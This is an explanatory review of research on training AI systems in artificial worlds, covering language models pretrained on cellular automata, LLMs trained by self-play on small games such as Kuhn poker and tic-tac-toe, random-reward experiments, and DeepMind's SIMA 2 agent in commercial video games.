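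The published tests leave out most of what people mean by general intelligence. None tried an agent in another team's simulator or on a real robot. The XLand agents kept the same controls throughout, received their goals in a fixed code instead of ordinary language, and never had to do arithmetic or work on a problem for days. The Kinetix agent could see its whole world, so it needed no memory, and there were no other players. DeepMind's later agent SIMA 2 plays games by other designers, but it is built on a language model, so its results can't show what an agent can learn from artificial worlds alone. A more demanding test would train an agent only on generated games and then measure how quickly it learned a game from a different designer, with new controls and a new kind of goal.

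## Language models trained on cellular automata

DeepMind compared only two levels of complexity, an empty room and 4,000 terrains. Cellular automata allow much finer comparisons. They are rows or grids of cells that all change at once according to a fixed local rule, and two rules of the same length can produce patterns of very different intricacy. Several research groups have trained language models to predict these patterns, which contain no human knowledge, and then measured what else the models learn more easily. The models take no actions and earn no reward, so the experiments test what a learner can gain only by observing a simple world.

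### An eight-bit rule

In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, who studied them systematically in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its outputs as a binary number. The outputs of Rule 30 are 00011110, which is 30 in binary:

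| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives the same rule as a formula, L XOR (C OR R). If the left cell is 0, the new cell is 1 when either of the other two is 1. If the left cell is 1, the result is the opposite. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces these rows:

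| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

From step 1 to step 2, the cell just before the three 1s becomes 1 because it and its neighbours form the pattern 001. The three 1s have the patterns 011, 111 and 110, so they become 1, 0 and 0. The cell after them has the pattern 100 and becomes 1. On a wider row, later steps look increasingly random.

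Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by what they do to a random starting row:

| Class | Typical behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | All the cells soon become the same | Rule 168 |
| II | Simple patterns that repeat | Rule 179 |
| III | Chaotic patterns that never settle down | Rule 30 |
| IV | Lasting structures that move and collide | Rule 110 |

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Its description is no longer than that of Rule 168, which quickly sets every cell in the row to 0.

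### One model for each rule

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained a separate model for each rule they selected, using the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each training example was a window of 60 successive rows, 100 cells wide. The model learned to predict the next row or, in another version, the row five steps ahead.

They then froze the inner layers of each network, gave it new input and output layers, and trained only those new layers on other tasks. Because the inner layers could no longer change, any difference between the models had to come from the automaton they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues measured the complexity of each rule's output by counting how many different substrings it contains, and compared this with performance:

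| Task | What the model predicted | Measure | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | The next colours of squares that stay in place | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzle | The next colour, rotation and position of several shapes | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess | The next move in games between strong human players | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
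| Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps | The best move | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |

On average, the models learned more from more complex rules, and those trained on Class IV rules did best at chess. The relationship is weak on the harder tasks. A straight-line relationship accounts for about 54% of the variation on the easy puzzle and 15% on the hard one (the squares of the correlations).

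Models trained on some chaotic rules (105, 146 and 150) did worse on the hard puzzle and on chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning is best at an intermediate level of complexity, the "edge of chaos", where a system is hard to predict but still has patterns to find. They suggest that these three rules may be too random.

This explanation is doubtful for Rule 150. Under that rule, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbors are 1. Rule 105 gives the opposite output. The patterns look chaotic, but they have an exact shortcut. After two steps, each cell depends on the same odd-or-even test, applied to itself and the cells two places away on either side. The distance is four after four steps, eight after eight steps, and so on for each power of two. Perhaps models learn little from these rules because one narrow calculation is enough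 to predict them. That would still support an intermediate optimum, but the number of different substrings would be a poor guide to where it lies.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on complex rules attended more to earlier rows, although the latest row contains everything needed to predict the next. They suspect that the models reuse these needlessly complicated solutions on other tasks. When they shuffled the order of the rows, the models took much longer to learn the easy puzzle.

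### Is exposure to complexity enough?

From these results, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence may require "only exposure to complexity". Their tests are too small to support this. On both puzzles, the models generally reached near-perfect accuracy with enough training, so complexity changed how fast they learned rather than what they could learn. On Nim, most models never got above 20%. The chess score measures how often a model predicted the human player's move, not how well it could play.

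The new layers also trained on the tasks themselves, for up to 1,000 passes through the data on the easy puzzle and 10,000 on the hard one, and everything the models learned about chess came from human games. A frozen network can be useful even if it has learned nothing, because a random network already mixes its inputs in many ways and a trained output layer can pick out the helpful combinations. Reservoir computing uses this effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a network with random weights as a baseline. The differences between rules still need explaining, but they support only the claim that predicting complex patterns can produce inner layers that are easier to reuse.

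### How a fixed rule can teach something new

The description complexity of an automaton's output is little more than that of its eight-bit rule and starting row. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, and propose a measure for observers with limited time.

Suppose that a learner must predict a million cells many steps into the future, given the starting rows. A model costs the length of its program plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. With invented numbers, three possible models might compare like this:

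| Model | Program length (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for every cell | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Track the moving structures and their collisions | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| Apply the rule step by step | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A learner with plenty of time should apply the rule. A learner that can't afford so many steps does best by tracking the structures, so it has to learn 20,000 bits of regularities that nobody wrote into the rule. Formally, the best model for data *X* within a time limit *T* is

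$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

where *P* ranges over all programs that run within the limit, |*P*| is the program's length, and the second term is the expected number of bits left to correct. The length of the best program, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure this learner can extract. The remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy, which looks random to the learner whether or not it really is. In the example, the epiplexity is 20,000 bits for the hurried learner and 500 for the patient one.

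Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Roughly, they add up how far the prediction error is above its final level at each step of training. The total is small if the error never falls or falls immediately, and large if the network keeps improving for a long time.

Networks were tested on three rules, each eight bits long, by asking them for the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 copies each cell's left neighbour and flips it. After 48 steps the flips cancel out and the row has only shifted, so the networks learned it almost immediately. They made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, which belongs to Class IV, they kept improving as they trained, and the epiplexity was high.

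In another experiment with Rule 54, one type of network predicted the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows first. With limited computation, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step method suddenly became better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the network had found the simple rule. Learning richer structure therefore helped only when the network had too little computation to calculate the final row exactly.

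Limited computation can also make a simple world impossible to learn in practice. Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of a 32-cell starting row and trained networks to predict the row after four steps of Rule 30. The computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to try every way of filling them in. Such growth is expected under the intractability objection, and here it occurred in a tiny world with an eight-bit rule. But the growth depends on the rule being hard to run backwards. When the researchers instead hid some of the probabilities used to generate a random sequence, the networks learned to estimate them from the sequence without this exponential growth in computation.

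Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be useless for other tasks. Epiplexity also explains the results of Zhang and colleagues less well than it first appears to. Applying an eight-bit rule once takes any learner little compute, so models that predict only the next row don't need shortcuts. Predicting five steps ahead should offer more to learn, yet the models trained that way did worse on the later tasks. This may be because training doesn't reliably find the shortest program, even when that program is easy to run.

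### Automata before text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on cellular automata before training them on text. Each automaton is a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell has one of ten colours. A small neural network with random, fixed weights chooses each cell's next colour from the three-by-three block around it. New weights give a new rule, so every training sequence can follow a different one. The language model has to infer the hidden rule from the grids it has seen so far, much as AdA had to discover the hidden rules of a new game.

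Many random rules produce grids that soon stop changing. To remove these, Lee and colleagues compressed each sequence with gzip, a program that replaces repeated stretches of data with short references. They kept a sequence only if the compressed file was more than half the size of the original. This filter removes simple sequences but does not exclude any for being too chaotic.

As a warm-up, the researchers trained their main models, which have 1.6 billion parameters, on 164 million automaton tokens, each representing a two-by-two patch of a grid. They then replaced the input and output layers and trained the whole network on text in the usual way. For comparison, they trained models with no warm-up and models with equally long warm-ups on sequences of matching brackets, general web text (C4) or educational web text (FineWeb-Edu).

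The measure was perplexity on new text. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 14 equally likely ones. Lower is better:

| Warm-up | Web text | Mathematical text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| C4 | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

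In the main experiments, warming up on automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. It worked better than warming up on 1.6 billion tokens of text, almost ten times as much data. Copying only the overall statistics of the warmed-up weights produced almost none of the benefit, so the models had learned something more specific. Most of what transferred was in the attention layers, which let a model use information from earlier tokens. After the warm-up, the models had 22 times as many "induction heads" as random networks. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came after it.

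The best level of complexity for the automata depended on the text the model trained on next. Web text benefited most from sequences that gzip compressed to more than 50% of their original size, while code benefited most from those it compressed to between 30% and 40%. Real web text compresses to between 60% and 70%, and code to 32%. No single "edge of chaos" is therefore best for every target, and Lee and colleagues suggest matching the automata's complexity to that of the target text. With automata of ten or more colours, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of automaton data.

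Gains in reasoning were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the share solved in a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. These models had also been trained on GSM8K's training problems. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with one attempt fell slightly.

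All these models still learned from human text. The largest, with three billion parameters, trained on 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times the number of automaton tokens. The models may have learned from the automata how to find patterns in a sequence, but the automata contained no facts, word meanings or human goals. The experiment shows that training on an artificial world can make learning from human text more efficient, but it is far from showing that such training could replace the text.

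### Later tests of the advantage

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model. Lee and colleagues had reported an 8.6% improvement, and Stern and colleagues obtained 5.4% with the same starting weights. When they made the random starting values of the input layer much smaller, as is common for this type of model, perplexity without any warm-up improved by 9.0% and the advantage of automata disappeared. They did not search for a new best amount of automaton data with these smaller values, but much of the original gain evidently came from comparing against a poorly initialised model.

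They also found that, with a fixed computation budget, training first on automata or brackets and then on text never gave a lower error in predicting new text than using the whole budget on text. This held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, and even when there were only 100 million tokens of text, which had to be repeated during training.

Stern and colleagues found a likely reason. The models started to lose their ability to predict automata as soon as text training began. Mixing some automaton data into every batch prevented this forgetting, but it did not significantly improve their predictions of text. The results also cast doubt on the comparison with 1.6 billion tokens of text. Restarting the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, between two stages of text training made the final model worse. Earlier studies had restarted it after their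 text warm-ups, which put those warm-ups at a disadvantage.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models. At three billion parameters, a warm-up on automata raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.2 percentage points and one on brackets raised it by 1.3, compared with about 0.2 for an equally long warm-up on ordinary text. At seven billion parameters, the gain from brackets fell to 0.6 points. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, and they trained most configurations only once. Stern and colleagues varied the starting weights but tested smaller models and concentrated on prediction error, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

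Yamaguchi and colleagues think the useful skill is retrieving information from far back in a sequence. To predict a cell, a model must find the same place in the previous grid, and to close a bracket, it must find the one that opened it. Both warm-ups improved the models' recall of word lists from earlier in a text but had an inconsistent effect on grammar. Another warm-up only required the model to remove repeated items, so it had to remember whether an item had appeared but not where. This warm-up lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points.

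The evidence on that last exercise is mixed. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Pretraining* that practice at removing repeated items did help models of up to 1.3 billion parameters learn language and code. In their tests on very small models, each exercise improved different skills. Practice with brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%, while practice with Rule 110 helped with adding numbers written backwards. The benefit vanished when they shuffled the training sequences. This suggests that models learn particular operations from simple worlds and benefit when their next task needs those operations.

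The benefit also depends on the main training data that follows. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from that data, leaving only code and mathematics, the gain from training on brackets first fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most of a model's training on synthetic data and then add a small, carefully chosen body of text. Stern and colleagues ran the closest test so far, using 50 to 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person might learn from. Extra training on automata helped, even with good starting weights, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. With 100 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, training on the same text again helped more than training on automata.

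## Language models trained on small games

The automata experiments trained models on an artificial world before text. Other researchers have reversed the order, taking language models already trained on a vast amount of human text and having them play very small games. These models start with far more than AlphaZero, which began its self-play with only the rules. The games are much simpler than the simulated digital workplaces in which AI companies now train their models. If practice at tic-tac-toe makes a model better at competition mathematics, the game may have taught it something general, or it may have brought out an ability the model had already learned from text.

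### How SPIRAL trains a model

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade goods they value differently. Training repeats five steps.

1. The program picks a game and describes the position in words, including which player the model is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a move. The program extracts the move and updates the game.
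3. The same model, now prompted as the other player, replies. The two roles alternate until the game ends.
4. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. A draw gives both 0.
5. The training procedure makes everything the model wrote as the winner more likely, including the reasoning, and everything it wrote as the loser less likely.

The last step is noisy because the two roles are not equally easy. Suppose the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest. The average reward is then 0.2 in that role and −0.2 in the other, so a win by the first player is weak evidence of good moves. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a separate baseline *b*, a running average of the reward *R*, for each role in each game. After every game it computes

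$$b\leftarrow 0.95\,b+0.05\,R,\qquad A=R-b$$

and uses the advantage *A* in place of the reward. In the example, a win for the first player gives an advantage of 0.76 and a loss gives −1.14. For the second player, a win gives 1.14 and a loss −0.76. Unexpected results therefore change the model more than expected ones.

A baseline like this hardly affects the average direction of the updates, but it makes them less erratic. Without it, the model stopped writing out its reasoning between steps 100 and 200 of training. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, leaving bare answers such as "bet", and its average score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues blame the erratic updates for this collapse. The reward depends only on who wins, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to keep reasoning. After the collapse, the updates also shrank to almost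 zero, which left the model little chance of recovering.

### A hand of Kuhn poker

Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king. The third card stays hidden. A player may bet one more chip. The opponent can then fold, losing the chip already in the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins.

In one of SPIRAL's examples, the model holds the jack and the opponent has bet. It compares calling, which is certain to lose two chips, with folding, which loses one, and folds.

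The queen is harder to play, because the opponent may hold the king or be bluffing with the jack. Suppose the opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack a fraction *q* of the time. The chance that a bet is a bluff is *q*/(1 + *q*), and the expected value of calling is

$$2\cdot\frac{q}{1+q}-2\cdot\frac{1}{1+q}=-\frac{2(1-q)}{1+q}$$

Folding loses one chip. If the opponent bluffs with half of its jacks, calling loses two thirds of a chip on average, so the player should call. If it bluffs with only a fifth of them, calling loses one and a third chips on average, so the player should fold. The two choices are equal when the opponent bluffs with a third of its jacks. In self-play the opponent's rate of bluffing changes as the model learns, so the model can't just memorise one answer.

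Liu and colleagues argue that the habits of separating cases and weighing their expected values carry over from games to mathematics. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematical problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These figures are weak evidence of transfer, because mathematical writing is full of case analysis and the model could have learned the habit there before it played poker.

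### Gains on reasoning benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of math problems, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and a broad test of academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro). For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba. The table shows average scores across these eight benchmarks. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions.

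| Model | Before | After imitation | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues got the same result for Qwen3-4B-Base when they repeated the training with three random seeds. The imitating model still did worse when it was trained on twice as many games.

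Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker has only six possible deals, so it can't have taught the model the facts and methods needed for competition mathematics. The model must have learned those from text, and the game taught it at most general habits for using them.

Training the same model on 12,000 mathematical problems with known answers raised its average by 12.0 points, compared with 10.5 for the games. Training it on the problems and then the games raised it by only about 14 points. The small additional gain suggests that the games and the problems improve much the same abilities, although gains also get harder as scores rise.

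The trained model could also play larger versions of its games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. It won 36% of these games on average, compared with 18% for the imitating model and 11% for the untrained one. Unlike AlphaZero's networks, a language model can take a description of any board as input.

### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) gives the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out abilities a model already has. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, on maths problems, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of problems.

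| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the necessary ability. Shao and colleagues point in particular to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it often does even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless. In a separate post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reports that an irrelevant prompt could raise the score by 19.4 points without any training.

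Random rewards barely improved Meta's Llama models or OLMo, an open American model, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from results on Qwen models.

It is still unclear why random rewards would improve a model. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the limit on how much one update can change the model. If the limit is 20%, a phrase with a probability of 0.05 can rise to only 0.06 in one update, while a phrase with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Random updates may therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

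*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's training text. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its own training datasets is among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't settle whether the test problems leaked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a 2025 essay that many such gains look large only because researchers underestimated the models' starting scores. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

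The effect may not be limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training models with random rewards on strings of meaningless tokens. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematical problem. The proposed explanation is that the instruction elicits useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

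### What SPIRAL's controls rule out

Liu and colleagues knew about the random-reward results and trained some models against other opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. They treat this as evidence that spurious rewards are not enough, but the rewards weren't random, because better play still wins more often against a random opponent. They did not try a coin-toss reward or a reward given only for using the right format.

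The experiments with fixed opponents are more convincing. After training on Kuhn poker against one of Google's Gemini models, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.4% on the benchmarks, slightly below its starting score. Training against a Mistral model gave 29.6%, and self-play gave 43.4%. The game and format were the same each time, so familiarity with them doesn't explain the gain from self-play. If almost any reward were enough for this model, the fixed opponents should have helped too. However, the model won none of its early games against Gemini, so its rewards at that stage contained almost no information. The comparison shows that self-play provides a better training signal, but not whether the model learns new reasoning from it or strengthens habits it already had.

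Some of SPIRAL's other results look more like abilities the model already had. Before training, self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although a tic-tac-toe win takes at least five. Most of these games probably ended because the model made an invalid move. In Pig Dice, a game kept out of training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and more than 97% after training on any one of the three games. A version of the model trained to follow instructions won 97.6% without this training, so the improvement probably reflects learning to take part properly more than learning to reason about dice.

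The differences between models also fit this explanation. Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematical text, gained 8.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also been trained to follow instructions, which may have already brought out some of the abilities that training on games would have. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had similar training, gained only one or two points.

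Part of the measured gain could also come from models learning to write their answers where the scoring program looks for them. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Many scoring programs look for the answer in a box, and the trained models had learned to put it there. In four pairs of models with seven billion parameters, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared when Lyu also accepted answers stated in the text. In a pair with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain disappeared. Lyu didn't test SPIRAL, and only two of SPIRAL's eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Liu and colleagues also gave the base model worked examples for those two, which should have reduced the problem.

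A more direct test would give the models many attempts at each problem. Training that only makes existing solutions more frequent should raise the share of problems solved at the first attempt, but not the share solved at least once in, say, a thousand attempts. In an experiment of this kind by Yue and colleagues, which Lyu cites, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. SPIRAL's published scores don't include this comparison. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, its average success rate rose from 9.6% to 19.7%, which is compatible with either explanation.

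### Rewarding transferable reasoning

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, object that a reward for winning teaches a model whatever helps it win. "The king usually wins, so bet" may earn as much as a calculation of expected value, although only the calculation is useful outside poker. They kept SPIRAL's three games but had GPT-4 judge the model's written reasoning, and changed the advantage to

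$$A'=\varphi A+0.2\,\psi$$

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the reasoning uses general concepts, clear structure and stated principles. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent during the game.

A win with an advantage of 0.76 has no effect on the model if both scores are 0, but its advantage rises to 0.96 if both are 1. φ also multiplies losses, so a loss with an advantage of −1.14 has no effect if both scores are 0 and counts as −0.94 if both are 1. The formula therefore makes the model learn mainly from the games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it won or lost, rather than simply rewarding abstract reasoning.

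On SPIRAL's eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.1% before training, 37.5% after Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL, and 43.3% after Stratagem. Without ψ, Stratagem's average was 40.8%. Some of the most striking gains come from very few problems. The score on the 2024 AIME doubled from 10% to 20%, which is six correct answers out of 30 instead of three.

These results support the claim that winning alone poorly predicts what will transfer. They also weaken the case for learning from games alone, because GPT-4's standard for good reasoning comes from human text. Feng and colleagues report no run that used GPT-4's scores without the game results, so those scores may account for much of the improvement. Transfer may also come through the prompts, because the published prompts for the games and the mathematical problems contain the same instruction to reason step by step and put the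 final answer in a box.

### Learning from a search program

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate programs, related to MuZero, by self-play on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. For each position, they turned the program's search into a written explanation that compares its chosen move with an alternative and follows the consequences. They checked every step by replaying it in the game.

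During training, the language model receives only the position and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the model also receives the explanation. At each word, training shifts the first model's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on 15 unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematical benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%. Most of that gain in mathematics didn't depend on strong play, because the score still reached 33.9% when a simple hand-written program supplied the moves and explanations without any search. The method barely changed the mathematics scores of Llama-3.1-8B (19.5% to 19.2%) or Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on (74.9% to 75.0%).

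Differences in starting scores make all these comparisons less reliable. Before training on games, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% on MATH-500 in Liu and colleagues' tests, 65.8% in Feng and colleagues' and 56.4% in Molfetta and colleagues'. That 17-point range is more than three times SPIRAL's gain on the benchmark. Across the six mathematical benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' model averaged 32.4% before training on games, about four points less than Molfetta and colleagues' model averaged afterwards. A gain from a low starting score may partly reflect the model learning how to take the test.

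### Do more games teach more?

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded SPIRAL's three games to 29 families by having a language model write new ones. Smaller models first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games, then trained through self-play. Qwen3-4B-Base's score across 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. Imitation using only SPIRAL's original games gave 60.6%, and imitation using ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8%.

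With the same number of examples, going from four game families to 23 raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all 29 families, scores stopped improving after about 1,000 examples. Such rapid improvement would be expected if training mainly brought out existing abilities, but the benefit of variety suggests that the content of the games matters too. Compared with SPIRAL's games, the larger collection helped Qwen3-4B-Base most in mathematics, where its score rose from 39.6% to 45.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to new betting and trading games whose scoring requires arithmetic. That fits the claim that an agent learns what its world contains, although the model was also copying arithmetic written by a much larger model.

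The starting model also mattered. Mistral-Nemo scored 43.1% before training and 42.7% after training to imitate play in SPIRAL's three games. Training on the larger collection raised its score to 47.9%, but training on ordinary reasoning problems raised it to 53.7%.

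## SIMA 2, Genie and the dispute over how rich a simulator can be

A language model can learn little from tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker beyond habits of reasoning. It might learn more from a richer world, but people can build only so many by hand. Google DeepMind has tried to get around this limit by training agents in commercial video games, which other companies have already spent years making, and by training neural networks that generate new worlds as an agent moves through them.

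### A language model at the keyboard

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built from Gemini, Google's family of language models. The agent receives an instruction and a stream of screen images, with no access to the game's internal data. It writes text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. Because its output is text, the agent can also reason in words before it acts. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house and walked there.

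SIMA 1, the predecessor of SIMA 2, could follow more than 600 short instructions, such as "climb the ladder", according to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025). But it had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, so it couldn't handle words that weren't in those descriptions.

Most of SIMA 2's gameplay data came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, and trained it to reproduce the players' actions. They mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its other abilities. The recordings contained no reasoning, so the team used a larger Gemini model to generate reasoning that fit a small selection of them. Finally, they trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on tasks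 whose outcome a program could check.

Pretraining on text and images did not teach Gemini to play games well. Without training on gameplay data, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks across the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%. After training on gameplay data, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to the success rate of experienced human players.

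The training made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks. It scored 8% lower in coding, 15% lower in competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions than the same Gemini model without the training. The SIMA Team considers these losses minor, but losing a fifth of the science score is substantial. SPIRAL's models, by contrast, improved at mathematics, perhaps because they wrote out their reasoning at every move, whereas most of SIMA 2's training data consists of key presses and mouse movements.

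### Two unfamiliar games

The team kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of SIMA 2's gameplay training. ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. For Minecraft, the team used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark, such as collecting coal or fighting zombies.

| Game | SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 | People playing for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA | Mostly limited to basic tasks, such as opening the map | Success rate more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's | About 32% success on 25 sampled tasks |
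| Minecraft | Completed 2 of the 50 kinds of task | Completed 26 of the 50 kinds; success rate more than 10 points above SIMA 1's | About 19% success on 16 sampled tasks |

The human players had general experience of video games and received written instructions on the controls and basic rules. The SIMA Team infers that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a human beginner, but warns against comparing the two directly. People often failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. The count of 26 kinds of Minecraft task is also not a success rate, since SIMA 2 could complete a kind of task and still fail at it on many attempts.

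Only the human players' first attempts counted, because people stop being beginners within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory of what it has done, and its large improvement in ASKA came from further training. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this difference in learning speed matters more than the starting scores.

ASKA and Minecraft come from other designers, so they are a harder test of generality than XLand's held-out games. But they were not equally new to SIMA 2. Gemini's training data contained a lot about Minecraft, and the team chose the game partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. ASKA only became available in June 2024, but it involves gathering, crafting and fighting, which SIMA 2 had practised in other games. SIMA 1 had practised in most of the same games and generalised poorly, so Gemini's knowledge probably accounts for much of the improvement.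 The team also changed the training data and methods, so comparing the two agents can't isolate that effect.

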